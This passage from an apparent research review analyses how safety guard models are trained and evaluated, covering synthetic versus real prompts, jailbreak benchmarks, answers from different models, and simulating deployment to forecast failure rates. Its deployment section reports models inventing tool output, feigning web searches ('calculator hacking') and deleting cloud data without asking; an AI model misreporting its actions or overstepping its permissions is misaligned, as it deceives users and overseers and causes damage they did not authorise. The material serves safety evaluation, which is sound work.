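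ToxicChat's popularity as training data also makes scores on it harder to interpret. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a small guard trained and tested on both ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. A high ToxicChat score for a guard like this is evidence that it suits the people who visited the Vicuna site in spring 2023, but weaker evidence that it suits other users.

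### How much human data other tasks need

WildGuard's ablation compares training with 1,888 real prompts to training with none, and tests no amounts in between. Researchers have varied the amount of real data in smaller steps for tasks outside safety. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) studies fact verification, where a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and question answering based on a text.

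In one study, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the source texts and a few human-written examples from each of eight existing datasets and had it write new claims or questions. They then replaced increasing shares of the human training examples with synthetic ones, kept the total the same, and tested the resulting models on human examples. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% reduced performance only slightly, while replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. In training sets of 5,000 examples, models trained with 125 human examples (2.5%) reliably performed better than models trained with none.

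Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. They trained models on synthetic sets of various sizes n and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = a₀ + a₁ log n

If adding 200 human examples raised the score to y, the synthetic set with the same score would have the size

n = exp((y − a₀)/a₁)

This usually meant adding at least ten times as many synthetic examples as human ones. The median number of extra synthetic examples was about 16,900 for one fact-verification dataset but only 237 for another. For questions about fairy tales, the median was about 36,900 and the mean was 282,000.

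These estimates are fragile because n depends exponentially on the score, so a change of only 0.7 × a₁ in the score doubles n. Ashok and May advise against taking the largest figures literally. They interpret these figures as a sign that human data may enable performance that no amount of synthetic data can reach.

The researchers ran a check that the guard experiments lack. Human training and test examples from the same dataset may share their writers' habits, which would give human data an unfair advantage, so the researchers trained fact-verification models on some datasets and tested them on another. Performance still fell as the synthetic share rose. The synthetic claims usually contained fewer duplicates than the human ones but still made worse training data, so counting duplicates could badly mislead someone judging a generated dataset.

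The human examples in Ashok and May's datasets came mostly from people writing for a dataset, so the 2.5% in this study is not comparable to the 2.2% of WildGuardMix that is in-the-wild. WildGuardMix without its in-the-wild prompts is still about 11% annotator-written, so by their results it should avoid the steep final drop. Yet removing those prompts lowered its ToxicChat score by ten points. Fact verification is a different task, but the contrast again suggests that dataset builders should count in-the-wild prompts separately from other human text.

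In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, where human examples are very scarce. Their tasks were recognising sentiment, topic and intent in 11 languages, and sarcasm in English, so this is not safety research either. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was given ten human examples for each dataset and generated 200 new ones per label. Smaller models trained on as few as 50 of these did better, on average, than the large model that generated them.

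With very few examples, synthetic data worked about as well as human-labelled data, but its benefit levelled off sooner as more examples were added. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic examples being less diverse and less informative. In some languages, going from 150 to 200 synthetic examples even reduced accuracy, because the models had begun to fit the quirks of the generated text.

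How much synthetic data can be used in training without much loss in performance depends on the task. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), which studies general language-model training, reports performance within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data and tests no share above 50%. Ashok and May found little loss in performance with 90% synthetic data. Developers of guard models have no good reason to adopt either figure.

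### Public prompts and new ones

A guard can also do badly on new prompts because it has overfit to public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and that of a guard from IBM's Granite Guardian family fell from 56.2% to 49.7%.

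These percentages are accuracy, the share of all prompts that a guard labels correctly. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything will score much higher on the public set. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 100 prompts too many, but its accuracy figures fit a total of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts across both sets.)

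The published figures are enough to separate this effect for individual guards:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The last two columns are estimates, given as ranges because the number of correct answers on the ten harmless new prompts is unknown. The apparent 26-point fall for Meta's Llama Guard 3 comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts, since it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however, did catch far fewer of the new harmful prompts.

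However, the new prompts do not come from users. Young wrote them for the study, mostly in professional language, such as requests framed as research or corporate security work. Young acknowledges that this may have favoured styles of attack that were expected to succeed. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, much smaller than the 57-point fall. More importantly, it is unclear whether a guard should flag all of these prompts. One that guards miss is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Kim and colleagues found that plain questions like this were the most common kind of security request in WildChat. Letting it through is probably the right decision for most of the people who ask it.

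Young suggests guards may have seen the public test prompts during training, but says the results cannot prove it. The new prompts are also more indirect, and Karne's experiments showed that indirect wording alone lowers detection. Either cause would make public scores too optimistic, but fresh prompts in the old style would correct only for memorised test items, because they would still leave out indirect requests.

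*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 guards and finds a similar contrast between test prompts and natural text. The five guards with the highest overall recall caught 99% to 100% of the 103 HarmBench prompts used, but 62% to 80% of the harmful items in RealToxicityPrompts. Those items are web text, not requests to a chatbot, and they were labelled harmful if their Perspective API score was above 0.5. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increased WildGuard's recall over the whole benchmark from 60% to 87%, although the guard and the text stayed the same. Some of the apparent weakness on natural text must therefore be disagreement about mild cases.

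### Ways to use a small real sample

A team with one or two thousand real requests can train on them, give them to a generator as examples to imitate, or hold them out for testing. Requests used for training or generation no longer provide an independent test, because they have influenced the training data.

The ablation supports training on real prompts, with the reservations already given. Harmless real prompts may deserve a larger share of the training data than they usually get. False alarms were the main reason the classifier trained on ToxiGen performed poorly, and ordinary requests are easy to find in any collection of conversations. WildGuardMix has only 944 of them. Adding several thousand more would take little effort, though a builder would need a better check for hidden harmful requests than the moderation tool provides.

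Seeding a generator with real prompts can make a tiny sample more useful. In experiments by Pecher and colleagues, synthetic examples generated from ten human examples improved a small model more than using those ten directly. Rao and colleagues similarly used jailbreak tactics from real chats as seeds. But seeding also reproduces the sample's flaws on a larger scale. If the sample contains mostly sexual requests, the generator will produce thousands more of them and nothing on how people ask about fraud. It is also likely to remove the odd phrasing that made the real prompts valuable.

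A team that has no test set of real requests should probably first set aside some of its real sample for testing. In WildGuard's ablation, removing the real prompts from the training data changed the score on the paper's own test by 0.2 points. Without ToxicChat as another test, Rao and colleagues would have had no reason to think that the real prompts made a difference for real users.

Suppose half of the 1,888 in-the-wild prompts had been kept for testing. With 472 harmful prompts and a recall of 70%, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect a 10-point drop in recall. The estimate would still be biased towards requests that are easy to flag, because the moderation tool selected the prompts. Training would have used the other half, and if guards behave at all like Ashok and May's models, that half would have provided most of the benefit. This is a guess,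 which could be tested by training the same guard with, say, 0, 125, 500 and 2,000 real prompts and evaluating each version on requests from users of a different product.

Researchers have to split the real prompts into training and test sets before any training or generation, and they should keep all of one user's messages in the same set, as Naous and colleagues did with WildChat. They should also keep copies of the same jailbreak together, or the guard will be tested on jailbreaks it saw in training. People should label the held-out prompts. Rao and colleagues paid their annotators $4,305 in total for three judgements on every item in WildGuard's test set, plus screening and audits. Having the same people label 944 held-out real prompts would probably have added less than half that amount.

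## Tests of guard models on answers from different language models

Even a dataset made up entirely of real prompts could mislead a developer about how well a guard model judges answers, because the form of an answer depends on the model that wrote it. A developer who adds a guard to a new chatbot usually has no labelled answers from that chatbot. Both the guard's training data and its published scores are based on answers from other models.

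### How WildGuardMix got its answers

Rao and colleagues sent their synthetic prompts to eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, OLMo-7B-Instruct, Vicuna-7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three versions of Dolphin, a series of open models retrained to refuse as little as possible. All except GPT-3.5 are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

To get both a refusal and a compliant answer for each prompt, the team added a sentence that either called the request harmless and asked the model to comply, or called it potentially harmful and asked the model to refuse. Without the sentence calling the request harmless, the models often refused prompts that only sounded dangerous. Having both answers helps train a guard model, because the prompt alone doesn't show whether the language model refused.

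GPT-4 then labelled the open models' answers, and the team recategorised those that had not followed the instruction. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority vote of human annotators 95% of the time for refusals but only 82% of the time for harm in answers. People often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so not all of the remaining 18% are GPT-4's mistakes.

The team also trained an early classifier and studied its errors. Most of the answers it misclassified were compliant but contained a warning or caveat, so the team had GPT-4 write more answers of the kinds it had misclassified. In one kind, the assistant takes a figure of speech literally, warns against violence and then helps anyway. In another, it completes several harmless tasks from a list and declines a harmful one. This produced 1,167 refusals and 1,167 compliant answers. They cover the weak points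 of one classifier on one set of answers, and a model that answers differently could expose other weak points.

### Why eight models are fewer than eight sources

Several of the eight models are related. One Dolphin model is a retrained Llama 3 8B and another is a retrained Mistral 7B, so each shares its origin with another model on the list. The three Dolphin models also share a developer and presumably much of their training data. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it partly imitates GPT-3.5.

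A standard formula for correlated samples shows how much such relationships matter. Suppose a guard's error rate varies from one response model to another, and the error rates on any two models have a correlation of ρ. An average over k models is then only as informative as an average over this number of unrelated models:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With eight models, the effective number is 2.6 if the correlation is 0.3 and 1.8 if it is 0.5. Adding more models of the same sort cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 3.3 for a correlation of 0.3. The correlation for WildGuard is unknown, but Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers, which suggests that it is above zero.

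The models probably didn't contribute equally to the harmful answers either. A model with strong safety training would often refuse a harmful request even when told to comply, while a Dolphin model would usually answer. If the Dolphin models wrote most of the harmful answers, a guard model could learn to associate harm with the style of one developer's models.

The instructions may also have changed the refusals. A model that refuses without being told to often names what it is reacting to in the request, but one told that a request is potentially harmful can simply repeat that, even when the request is about the social security number of a fictional character, Captain Ahab. Models told firmly to refuse or comply may also produce fewer partial refusals than they would without instructions. GPT-4's hard cases partly make up for this, but GPT-4 was also following instructions when it wrote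 them.

These differences could make a guard model look worse or better than it is. Spontaneous refusals may be easier to recognise if deployed models rely on stock phrases, and harder if they decline tactfully by changing the subject.

### Leaving one model out

A fairly simple experiment would measure how much an unfamiliar response model matters. Researchers would train one guard on answers from all eight models and another on answers from seven, with the same number of examples, and test both on the eighth model's answers to new prompts. For a response model m, the cost of unfamiliarity is:

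gap(m) = error on m's answers without m in training − error on m's answers with m in training

Repeating this for every model and averaging the gaps estimates the gap to expect on answers from a new model, if the new model differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other. A much newer model may differ more. Researchers would also need to leave out whole model families, because removing one Dolphin model still leaves two in the training data.

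The existing test data are too small to reliably detect a five-point drop in recall on answers from a held-out model. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 310 harmful answers from each held-out model, assuming that the two guards being compared disagree on a tenth of them. WildGuardMix's test set has 285 harmful answers from all its response models combined.

Neither of the two test sets that Rao and colleagues created includes answers from an unfamiliar model. One is the WildGuardMix test set. For the other, they collected new answers from the same eight models to the prompts in XSTest, the test for excessive refusals. WildGuard's F1 score for detecting harmful answers was 94.7 on the XSTest answers and 75.4 on the WildGuardMix test set.

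They also used older public datasets with answers from Alpaca models, which are not among the eight. WildGuard's F1 was 84.4 on one of these, BeaverTails, and 64.2 on another, SafeRLHF. It may have scored higher on BeaverTails than on its own test because a larger share of the answers are harmful, rather than because unfamiliar answers are easier to judge. Harmful answers make up 55% of the BeaverTails sample described in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), but only 17% of the answers in WildGuardMix's test set. If WildGuard's precision and recall on its own test were both 75.4%, the same recall and false alarm rate would give an F1 of about 84 on BeaverTails, close to its actual score.

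The same calculation predicts an F1 of about 84 on SafeRLHF, 20 points above the actual score. Unfamiliar writing probably does not explain the gap, because SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails and its answers also come from Alpaca models. A more likely explanation is that the two datasets differ in what they count as harmful.

A further trial used WildGuard to filter prompts and answers for Tulu 2, another model not on the list. With WildGuard, Tulu 2 answered 2.4% of 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, down from 79.8%, and refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from 0% to 0.4%. But WildGuard had been trained on prompts made by a similar procedure, so it may have blocked most of the harmful requests based on the prompt alone. In that case, how Tulu 2 phrased its answers made little difference.

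### Answers from ten models

Liu and colleagues compared guards across response models directly. They took 602 answers to jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, split them by the model that wrote them, and kept the ten models with the most answers. Each of the ten subsets contains between 33 and 69 answers. The researchers tested nine guards, including these four:

| Guard | Source of its training answers | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
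|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Meta's internal Llama models | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |
| HarmBench classifier based on Mistral | Several models | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |

Liu and colleagues attribute the steadier scores of the last two guards to training on answers from several models. That is plausible, but having trained on a model's answers does not explain the pattern of scores well. Llama-Guard was trained on answers from Llama models, yet it scored lowest on Llama 2, as did seven of the other eight guards, regardless of their training data. WildGuard scored higher on Zephyr, Starling and Qwen, whose answers it had not trained on, than on Vicuna, whose answers it had.

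Llama 2 may stand out because it gave so few harmful answers. Liu and colleagues do not state how many answers in each subset were harmful, but the scores allow an estimate. F1 equals twice the number of harmful answers caught, divided by that same number plus the misses and false alarms, so it must be a ratio of whole numbers, which limits the possible counts. All nine guards' scores fit if about 7 of Llama 2's 69 answers and about 28 of Zephyr's 33 were harmful. Other counts are possible, especially for Llama 2, but these show how the share of harmful answers can affect F1.

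Suppose two guards behave identically on both response models:

| Invented guard | F1 with 7 of 69 answers harmful | F1 with 28 of 33 answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of harmful answers, flags 5% of harmless ones | 77 | 94 |
| Catches 85% of harmful answers, flags 35% of harmless ones | 34 | 89 |

The first guard's scores are close to WildGuard's, and the second's are close to Aegis-Guard-Defensive's. The wide range of scores for Aegis-Guard-Defensive could therefore come from frequent false alarms rather than from training on a single model's answers, since false alarms lower F1 most when harmful answers are scarce.

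Chance could also account for much of the variation. If Llama 2 gave seven harmful answers, WildGuard's score of 80.0 fits catching six, missing one and raising two false alarms. Missing one more would have lowered the score to 71.4. Llama-Guard's score of 44.4 fits catching two with no false alarms, but it also fits catching six with 14 false alarms, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the guard missed harmful answers or flagged too many harmless ones.

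The HarmBench classifiers are weak evidence that varied training data helps, because their developers had used these same 602 answers for validation. WildGuard is the only other guard in the comparison that Liu and colleagues say was trained on varied answers, and it also differs from the rest in its underlying model, its definition of harm and its training on jailbreaks. Training on answers from several models may well help, but this experiment cannot measure how much.

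In a test more informative about synthetic data, Liu and colleagues replaced the answers to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix with a single space. A blank answer is harmless whatever the prompt, but three versions of Llama-Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% to 63% after safe prompts and only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones. The models were classifying the prompt instead of the answer, so any difference between synthetic and real prompts could also affect how they classify answers.

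### The same content in another style

Researchers can test the effect of style alone by rewriting an answer without changing its content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from JailbreakBench, another safety test, and had a Mistral model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. New human labels, made without sight of the original ones, matched them for at least 99% of the answers in each style.

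Multiplying the published error rates by 50 gives the number of mistakes:

| Guard | Harmful answers missed: original | As a list | As news | As a story | Harmless answers flagged: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

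Bulleted lists made almost no difference, which is mildly reassuring because a new chatbot is more likely to differ from older ones in its use of lists and headings than to answer everything as a story. When answers were written as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful ones, and WildGuard missed six instead of one. WildGuard's increase is only five answers, and if no answer changed in the other direction, chance would produce five changes in the same direction about one time in 16.

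The three guards that missed more harmful stories also flagged fewer harmless ones. The story form may therefore have moved their scores towards "safe" whether or not the content was harmful, and a different cut-off for stories might recover some of the lost recall. Eiras and colleagues did not test this. They also rewrote answers from existing models, so the rewrites don't show what kinds of content a new model might add.

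### Shifts in model, attack and subject

When a guard is tested on answers from a new model, the requests and attack methods often change too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) separates the effects of these three changes. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, both as plain requests and with four kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale, with partial compliance counted as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

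On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, many judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1's answers and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Accuracy depended on which model wrote the answer, even when the wording of the request stayed the same. The effect of the response model also varied with the attack, so a correction measured for one combination of model and attack would not necessarily suit another.

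Changing the cut-off could not fix this. On Llama 3.1's answers, the probability that JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy also depended on the subject of the request. Keeping only the 41 most consistently judged requests raised average accuracy to 70%, from a starting point that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

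Guards may do much better than guessing in ordinary use despite these figures, because the researchers asked people to rate only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. Of these answers, 78% turned out to be harmless, and the first judge had wrongly flagged every one of them. Suppose the first judge wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless answers, and a second judge flags 40, including 30 of those 50. The second judge correctly classifies 96% of the 1,000 answers but only 40% of the 50 that reach the annotators.

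The high share of false alarms is also partly due to how researchers search for failures. Some attacks try thousands of variations of one request, and most get a refusal or an irrelevant answer, so even a judge with a low false alarm rate will flag many harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is therefore strong evidence against relying on automatic verdicts to count successful attacks, but weaker evidence about how well a guard would perform on everyday conversations.

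### Answers that older lists leave out

Many chatbots now look up documents before they answer, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied it in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*. They collected 6,795 harmful requests from existing safety tests and added five Wikipedia passages to each. Eight models wrote 54,179 answers. Five guards judged every answer twice, once with only the original request and once with the passages as well. The answer was the same both times, and harmless passages should not have affected the verdict.

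On average, the guards changed their verdict in 8.4% of cases, with a range of 5% to 15%. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong and 36% from wrong to right. If those proportions hold for all the changes, accuracy fell by about 2.4 percentage points. A developer who had tested the guard only without documents would have missed this modest average loss.

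A single passage caused most of the effect. For the least stable guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 12.4% of verdicts changed with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The effect of the response model depended on the guard. Answers from Gemma 7B led to the fewest changed verdicts for two versions of Llama Guard but the most for gpt-oss-20b, so a result for one guard may not apply to another.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese answers from newer and much larger models. Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5 each answered the same 538 risky questions and statements, and 8,877 versions of them reworded to get past safeguards. The researchers wrote most of the original items by hand and took none from real conversations. Three language models proposed labels for the 37,660 answers, a fourth reviewed disagreements, and experts checked samples, with more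 checks where the models had disagreed.

On the reworded prompts, none of the seven guards tested, including WildGuard, had both the highest recall and the lowest false alarm rate. The dataset includes each guard's verdict on every answer, so readers can calculate recall and false alarm rates separately for each response model on the same prompts. This avoids the main problem with the ten-model comparison.

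Newer models are difficult to include in such tests because they rarely give unsafe answers to unmodified prompts. Only 0.9% to 3.4% of these answers were unsafe, or about 5 to 18 per model, which is far too few to estimate a guard's recall. The reworded prompts produced unsafe answers 12% to 30% of the time, but a guard's recall on those may differ from its recall on the rare failures in ordinary use.

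Yang and colleagues switched off the models' "thinking" mode and kept only the final answers, so their results do not cover the reasoning traces that many current models write before they answer. None of the eight models behind WildGuardMix writes a separate trace. A trace might include a discussion of how to install a hidden tracking app and end with a decision to refuse. Whether that trace is harmful depends partly on whether the user can read it, and a label for a single answer does not record this.

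In their tests on answers, Liu and colleagues set a maximum length of 500, presumably counted in tokens, the word fragments that models process. A reasoning trace can be many times longer, and a guard that reads only the beginning would miss the rest.

Sessions in which a model uses tools differ even more from WildGuardMix's pairs of one prompt and one answer. If an assistant reads a folder, compresses the files and sends them to an outside address, each step may look routine, but the combination may be harmful. The final message to the user might be only "Done." A guard model for such sessions needs a record of the actions and of what the user authorised, which adding chat answers from more models would not provide.

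### Collecting wider and newer sets of answers

WildChat-50M could widen the range of response models. Feuer and Hegde had more than 50 open models answer the same real prompts, far more models than in WildGuardMix, and did not instruct them to refuse or comply. Many of these models are related, so the formula for the effective number still applies. The prompts come from WildChat, so groups missing from its users are missing here too.

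Researchers would still need to find and label the harmful answers. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured on unmodified prompts, collecting 310 unsafe answers from one model would take roughly 9,000 to 33,000 risky prompts. Older and smaller models probably give unsafe answers more often, so it might take fewer prompts with the WildChat-50M models, but a guard for a current chatbot needs examples from current models.

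Having people label 9,000 answers would cost about $22,500 at the roughly $2.50 per item that Rao and colleagues paid. It would be cheaper to have them label only the answers that at least one of several guards flags, plus a random sample of the rest. If they read one in ten of the unflagged answers, each harmful one they find counts as about ten in the estimate of recall. That estimate will be imprecise if they find only a few, but it won't assume that every unflagged answer is harmless. Agreement among guards can't replace human labels, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

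Researchers have also tried simpler adjustments to existing guards, with small gains. Temperature scaling divides a guard's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. On the HarmBench jailbreak answers, it reduced the average mismatch across nine guards from 20.3 to 17.1 percentage points. It does not change which label gets the higher score. For answers based on retrieved documents, She and colleagues instructed guards to ignore the documents, which slightly reduced changed verdicts for all five guards. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason reduced its share of changed verdicts by about 1.5 percentage points.

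A dataset's builders could also add new response models regularly and test the existing guard on each model's answers before training on them. They would keep the prompts and labelling rules the same and report recall and false alarms separately for each response model. Each addition would then work like the leave-one-model-out test, except that the unfamiliar model would be a new one that developers were about to deploy.

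## Evidence from deployed systems

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model before release by having it answer real requests from users' conversations with the previous model. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked the resulting forecasts against users' conversations with a deployed model.

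### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The simulation has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
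4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels each answer for every tracked failure. The share of answers with a given failure is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the rates.

Running an unreleased model on recent real requests avoids the need for both a generator and a fixed list of response models. The requests come from P, the distribution of real requests, as it was a few weeks or months earlier, and the answers come from the model itself. Errors can still arise if users' requests change after the release, or if the simulated environment, including its software and tools, differs from the real one.

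Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were misconduct, such as inventing the output of a tool. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, though they had improved the simulation after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier versions were retrospective.

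### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast accuracy as a multiplicative error, the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. In the paper's example, if a failure occurs in 10 of 100,000 answers, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 both have an error of 1.5. The median error across all the forecasts was 1.5.

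These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Failure | Forecast from simulation | Estimate from difficult prompts | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | – | 65.0 | 206.8 |
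| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | – | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though the model had searched for something.

A naive forecast that assumes nothing will change has a median error of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4, based on the published rates for all 20 failures, which is about the same as simulation's error. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would do better than the naive forecast, but their test did not support it. Simulation was more useful where behaviour changed, coming closer than the naive forecast for eight of the 11 failures whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

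The "difficult prompts" column is relevant to safety datasets in general. OpenAI took these prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and chose them for being hard. To convert scores on them into predicted rates, the researchers fitted a line for each type of failure to the results of three earlier models. On extremism, none of the models gave an unsafe answer to the prompts, but the actual rate rose from 0.9 to 4.6 per 100,000. Across all the releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

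A line fitted to three points is a crude way to convert the scores, and another method might have worked better. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about selected samples. Using real prompts did not correct for how they were selected, and the harmful in-the-wild prompts in WildGuardMix were also selected.

### Old requests and imperfect surroundings

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users in the simulation. This let them isolate the effect of changes in what people asked, by comparing these answers with the model's answers to GPT-5.2's users, and the effect of the simulated environment, by comparing them with GPT-5.4's real answers.

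The largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error for any failure would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the answers with software that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this. Requests from a few months earlier were therefore a fair substitute for new ones on the same product, but even with real requests, a slightly inaccurate environment could make the forecast badly wrong.

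Requests change even while the model stays the same. The rates of many failures varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation could come from updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions, so it isn't a precise measure of how fast users change. But it suggests that a collection of real messages from a single fortnight, like ToxicChat, may be unrepresentative for reasons unrelated to who its users were.

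Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and change things as they go. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' replies. A judge model shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model was also given the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So generated material can be hard to distinguish from real material, at least for this judge, when it is based closely on real records, which dataset builders who start from a list of harms do not have.

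OpenAI has kept using the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of the already deployed GPT-5.5 matched its actual rates of disallowed content with a median error of 1.2 and of misconduct with a median error of 1.5. Because the simulation had GPT-5.5 answering its own users, these figures measure only the error from the simulated surroundings. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but later changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check of them infeasible.

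For the company's internal coding work, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, on which Astra was flagged for serious misconduct about half as often as Sol.

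### What the rates do and do not measure

The forecast error compares two failure rates measured by the same grader, so a grading mistake that affects both can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose a failure really occurs in 2 of 100,000 answers in the simulation and 8 of 100,000 after release, so the forecast is off by a factor of 4. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it adds about 10 to each count. The measured rates become 12 and 18 per 100,000, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.5. OpenAI checked its graders before using them, but it acknowledges that their labels may be imprecise for rare failures, and almost all of the failures it measured are rare.

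Graders also read the models' private reasoning to detect misconduct such as concealing uncertainty. This works only as long as the reasoning reveals the models' intentions.

The traffic Williams and colleagues studied excluded business accounts, requests through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history), and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with embarrassing or incriminating questions are presumably more likely to use Temporary Chats. The forecasts and the outcomes both came from the remaining traffic, so their agreement does not show whether the forecasts would be accurate for the excluded groups.

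The method is likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing even one case, but a product with a hundred million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. Some of these rare failures could be the most dangerous ones. Written and generated attacks are therefore still useful for testing failures that a random sample of real traffic would probably miss.

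The actual rate of disallowed content may be the most useful number for guard models. The 11 kinds of disallowed content together appeared in at most 312 of 100,000 answers by GPT-5.4 (0.31%), compared with 17% of the answers in WildGuardMix's test set. If a guard catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones, 79% of its alarms would be correct at WildGuardMix's rate of harmful answers, but only about 5% at GPT-5.4's. OpenAI defines harm differently from WildGuardMix, but no plausible difference in definitions would explain the whole gap.

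A company could test a guard model the same way as a chatbot, by running it on the simulated answers and having people check a sample of its classifications. This would estimate its false alarm rate on the traffic and response model it will be deployed with.

### WildChat in place of private traffic

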